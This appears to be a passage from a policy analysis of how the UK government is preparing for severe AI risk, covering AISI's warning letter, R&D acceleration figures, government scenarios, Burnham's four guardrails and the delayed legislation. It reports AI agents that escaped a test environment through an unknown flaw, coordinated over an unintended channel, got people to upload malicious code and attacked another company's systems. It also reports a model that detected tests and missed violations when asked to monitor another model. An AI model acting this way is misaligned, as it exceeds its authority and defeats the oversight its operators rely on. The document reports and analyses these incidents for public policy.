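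The letter also said that existing methods for keeping AI safe have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The report also attributes to the letter the claim that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript shows that Burnham said this himself, between the two quotations, and so went further than his advisers on this point.

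The directors hedged their conclusion twice, with "highly uncertain" and "could", and gave no probability. A Treasury official would plan very differently for a 5% chance than for a 60% one. Still, the directors told a Prime Minister in writing that the present course might end in a loss of control, a very different message from the Action Plan's forecasts about growth.

AISI explained its reasoning in a background paper, *Technical primer*. AI agents at the leading companies already write code, run experiments and repair research software, and in some projects they propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This feedback loop could make AI advance faster than its capabilities can be measured and its safeguards tested. Each generation of AI would also do more to shape the next.

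The loop could slow down if later discoveries are harder to make than earlier ones, or if some research tasks are hard to automate. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that a large enough number of AI researchers could overcome both obstacles. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and companies could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers at once. This depends on whether more researchers help much when each experiment also needs scarce computing power, which nobody has settled.

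Much of the letter's evidence comes from the companies, according to ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). OpenAI reported that for each day one of its researchers works, the AI agents they direct now do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of 2026. The agents finish almost half of their longer research tasks without help. Anthropic reported that AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

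Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. Six days of agent work might save a researcher a week or produce experiments that no one needed. Anthropic also decides what counts as AI leading a piece of work. Both companies gain from appearing to be ahead, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have reason to understate such numbers.

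METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, supplied better evidence, though it too relied on internal data from Anthropic. According to *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter to Byrne from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, METR found that on well-specified tasks Anthropic was probably improving its models at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, whereas ai-monitor attributes all of it. If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, Anthropic would have reached about one and a half times the old rate without it, so AI has made progress only about a third faster than it would otherwise have been.

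Some of the evidence that oversight is weak comes from AISI's own tests, so it depends less on company figures. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, identified most runs as tests even though the testers had tried to disguise them. It also missed a substantial share of known violations when testers asked it to check another model's behaviour. These results come from one model, but they bear directly on whether companies can rely on AI to supervise AI. The letter also cited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems, and OpenAI found out only when the victim reported it.

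AISI can partly check independently that oversight is falling short, but it relies on the companies to tell it how quickly AI is speeding up their research. Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either, because Anthropic removed material it considered commercially sensitive from the published version. White accepted that this makes verification hard and declined to give MPs the full text. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, 4 December, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

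## How ministers are preparing for severe AI risk

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on science, published *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) on 15 June, five months before AISI's directors wrote to Burnham. In one of its five scenarios, AI systems hide their aims and resist control. AISI and DSIT helped the office write the scenarios.

### The five scenarios

The forecasters started from six uncertainties: AI's capabilities, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries. They combined different outcomes for these into five scenarios for 2030 and sorted the scenarios by how fast AI improves.

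| Scenario | Progress by 2030 | What AI can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth, job losses in certain sectors, most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Same as Slow Burn | Modest growth, considerable job losses, weak security |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom, with people still involved in most tasks |
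| Transformation Economy | Continues | Same as Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses, severe risks from AI with aims of its own |

In three of the five scenarios, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by 2030, which is close to the definition of AGI. Officials chose scenarios that would stretch policymakers' assumptions and declined to estimate how likely any of them is, so the count doesn't imply a 60% chance of AGI by then.

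In the Take-Off scenario, AI overtakes human experts from 2029, while the United States and China race and neglect safety. The AI systems have accidentally picked up hidden goals during training and have significant control over critical systems, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

The forecasters labelled their work "not a statement of policy", and no department has to act on it. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that she hoped departments would use it as a "shared baseline". She added that officials had used an earlier set of scenarios to test policies, but she didn't name any that changed as a result.

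The forecasters recommend some exercises. In one that Global Government Forum describes, officials ask how they would know which future was arriving and what they would need to measure. A department that did this properly would have something close to a trigger, but each department can choose whether to do the exercise.

Even well-chosen measurements might give little warning. According to AISI's November letter, quoted in *Burnham* (Self, 2026), clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If this is right, planners will have to act on weaker evidence and accept some false alarms.

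### Agents that exceeded their instructions

On 7 September Narayan told Parliament that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had several times gone beyond what their operators intended. One agent used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel their operators had not intended. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

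All of this happened in testing or development, sometimes after researchers had deliberately lowered the safeguards. Narayan said that existing good practice would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He also said that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so meeting those standards was evidently not enough. Ministers had described AI with the wrong aims as a long-term risk in 2021, five years before a minister explained to Parliament how agents had got out.

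He announced £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build the government's ability to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. The second is one of the few British policies that would make little sense if AI remained a passive tool.

In his speech at Imperial College five weeks later, Narayan compared the present with 1833, when the government appointed its first four factory inspectors. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, he said, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. AISI has the opposite problem, with more than a hundred technical experts and no law to enforce. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make legislation necessary.

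The package that came with the speech consists mostly of plans to study the issues. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to "look at" how companies could identify and report near misses. For example, an AI agent might escape its test environment but do no damage because an engineer notices in time. Airlines collect reports of near misses because these are more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Without a duty to report, the public may hear about an AI near miss only if the company chooses to disclose it.

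Ministers also said they would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from loss of control of AI. The bill sets security rules for these services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A stronger version might make it harder for a rogue AI agent to break into a hospital's systems, but it would do little to regulate the company that built the agent.

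Planning for agent incidents may prove more important. The Cabinet Office warned that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. For example, if an agent copied itself between several cloud providers overnight, officials might have to decide which services to shut down before they had time to meet. Staff at AISI and the NCSC are working out what the response should be.

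### The Prime Minister's four guardrails

On Friday 27 November, hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits. The following Monday, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of Commons committees, that the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools (House of Commons Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He said staff had followed a rehearsed plan and taken services offline, payments were continuing, and investigators had found no sign of stolen personal data. He added that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

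The rehearsed plan is a good example of preparedness, but it dealt with attacks by people using AI. An AI system acting on its own might behave quite differently.

Burnham then proposed four principles, or guardrails, for countries to agree on:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
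3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

In Byrne's transcript, Burnham suggests that the outside experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". The Prime Minister's Office left this out of its summary. Embedding them would be a big change because they could see for themselves how far AI was speeding up research. AISI now has to learn this largely from the companies.

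The first guardrail would be the hardest to honour. AISI warns that existing safety methods may prove inadequate, so a government could sign up in good faith without anyone knowing how to comply. The fourth could divide the G20, the group of major economies. Chinese developers release many open-weight models, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes are difficult to control after release. The four guardrails do not limit how capable a model may become or state when a developer must stop.

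AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20's meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Burnham wants G20 members to adopt them as a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host in Manchester in November 2027. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will have grown about fivefold by then. Burnham accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

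He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It needs no legislation, and it could settle disputes between the business department, which wants investment, and the Cabinet Office, which houses AISI. Its remit covers both unlocking AI's opportunities and managing the technology safely, so how much it does about severe risk will depend on its agenda.

In early December 2026 the main measures stood as follows.

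| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Using AI to find flaws in government systems | Under way; two pilots helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential flaws |
| Capability to respond to AI agent incidents | Funded from a shared £115 million; officials are still designing the response |
| AI cabinet committee | Announced |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Promised; not yet law |
| Protection against loss of control through the bill | Under study |
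| Near-miss reporting | Under study |
| Extending the bill to government services | Ministers promise a review |
| National Cyber Action Plan | Promised for 9 December |
| Support for checking developers' safety claims | Details promised |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for November 2027 |
| Binding law on frontier developers | Promised in 2024; no timetable |

The entry on government services is a strange response to the DWP attack. Ministers will amend the bill to commit themselves to reviewing whether departments such as the DWP should follow the bill's rules.

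### The Budget's security money

The largest security item HM Treasury listed in October was £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. AISI receives £120 million. A centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities in infrastructure receives £70 million, and a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence, receives £60 million.

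These items add up to £415 million. The Prime Minister's Office gives a total of £500 million, which also covers protection for schools, hospitals and councils. If that total includes the £165 million for biosecurity, £85 million is left for the schools, hospitals and councils. If it doesn't, the listed items come to only £250 million and the other £250 million is unexplained. The two announcements are consistent with either reading. It is also unclear whether the £165 million includes any of the biosecurity money Narayan announced in September, so adding all the announcements together could count some of it twice.

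Most of this spending would be worthwhile even if AI progress slowed, because hospitals need protection from ordinary hackers and better surveillance would help against a natural pandemic. It is therefore weak evidence that ministers expect transformative AI. AISI's funding is stronger evidence, as is whatever share of the £115 million goes to agent incidents.

The Treasury set aside £10 million a year, about 30p for each person in work, to study how AI will change jobs and how Britain should prepare. A small research budget is defensible while few firms report cutting staff because of AI, but it covers only research, and there is no reserve to fund a response. In the government's Transformation Economy scenario, AI displaces a large proportion of office and professional workers by 2030. If that happened, a two-year study would leave ministers about two years to act on its findings.

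### What Britain can bargain with

Burnham cannot command companies or other governments, so he has to persuade them. He has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to developers who want independent evaluations. He also has the G20 presidency, which lets him set the agenda, though G20 agreements have no legal force.

The companies' own fears may help Burnham more. Before giving evidence, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and he told MPs that some people in the laboratories thought intervention was needed. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so it may welcome a rule that slows everyone. Britain could then act as a broker without having to threaten anyone. But companies may lose enthusiasm once a rule costs them money. The White House also showed in September that it could interrupt British testing with a request.

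Liz Kendall, the former technology secretary, wants Britain to gain influence by becoming an "indispensable partner" in AI. *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026) calls for far more public money for British AI companies and a target for the state to buy their products. This would be hard to achieve, since she also reports that venture capitalists put $194 billion into American AI last year, more than six times the total for Britain and the EU. New British companies are unlikely to give Burnham much leverage by November 2027.

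Britain also depends on the companies it hopes to influence. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the Treasury is paying for the laboratory. Clifford has taken a job at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, called a global lobbying role. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she said he planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers what safeguards they had put in place.

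### The law that has not arrived

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful developers. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November MPs asked Burnham whether he would introduce an AI bill, and he replied that international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that there is no timetable.

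Two parliamentary committees had pressed the government to do more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called the existing law "patchy and confused". The committee objected that developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their models, even though those organisations are often weaker and less able to spot a fault. For instance, a council that buys a system to assess benefit claims cannot see how the developer trained it. Ritchie and others who want to regulate the models themselves start from the same problem, since only the developer can fix a dangerous ability before thousands of customers have it. The government replied on 20 November, stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

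Byrne's committee identified ten gaps in *Guardrails for growth*. They include the lack of any power to compel access or halt a release, and inadequate controls on models that companies use internally. The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers. It had recently heard from some who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

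Kendall defends the international approach by arguing that British law alone cannot deal with the worst risks, because a dangerous AI built overseas could kill people in Britain just as easily. This is a good argument against relying on a British power to halt releases, but a poor reason to delay whistleblower protection for people who work in London or a duty to report incidents involving models sold in Britain. Parliament could pass both without other countries' agreement, and Burnham would then have a working example to show the G20.

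### How seriously ministers take the warnings

Critics argue that a government that really expected AGI would treat it as an emergency. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020, but Burnham, after telling MPs that AI was at a tipping point, set a target a year away. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) reports that two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience". A second account would help in a cyber-attack on a bank but would do little to protect people from superintelligence.

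One objection to the comparison with Covid is that people were already dying in March 2020, whereas AISI's directors described themselves as "highly uncertain". Hasty law on a poorly understood technology could also do harm. But uncertainty should affect how much ministers do, and a narrow law requiring companies to share information would be a modest response even to a 5% risk.

Kendall makes a milder charge. She wrote on 30 November that AI could only work for Britain if it was a top priority for government, and that "This has not been the case so far". She ran the technology department for part of that time. She proposes a named AI minister in every department, like the Brexit ministers of the last decade, with a strategy tied to the next Spending Review. A few hours after she published this, Burnham announced his cabinet committee, which partly addresses her criticism. Departmental ministers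 would still be useful, because somebody would be responsible for deciding what Take-Off or mass job losses would mean for schools or pensions. Their task would be vaguer than that of the Brexit ministers, who were preparing for a single event.

Some campaigners want to prevent an AI emergency by banning superintelligence. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit its development, deployment and operation in Britain. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Sobel used a procedure that lets backbenchers make a short case for a new law, and bills introduced this way rarely pass without ministers' support.

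A ban on superintelligence would have to take effect before anyone builds it, so regulators would need to set limits on something they can measure earlier, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test. Neither is a reliable guide to superintelligence. A ban in Britain alone would also leave American and Chinese laboratories free to continue. The signatories also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, which could address this problem. Burnham's four guardrails would let companies build superintelligence as long as people could control it.

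Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that researchers disagree about what AI's risks are and how likely they are. This disagreement is the best argument for planning for more than one path of AI progress, as the Government Office for Science recommends. Its forecasters advise departments to look for measures that work in several futures. Incident reporting would be useful in all five scenarios. Temporary incomes for displaced workers would matter most in the Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, and ministers could prepare the payment system now without paying anyone. A power to halt a release would also have few drawbacks while unused, although it might lead some companies to launch their models later in Britain.
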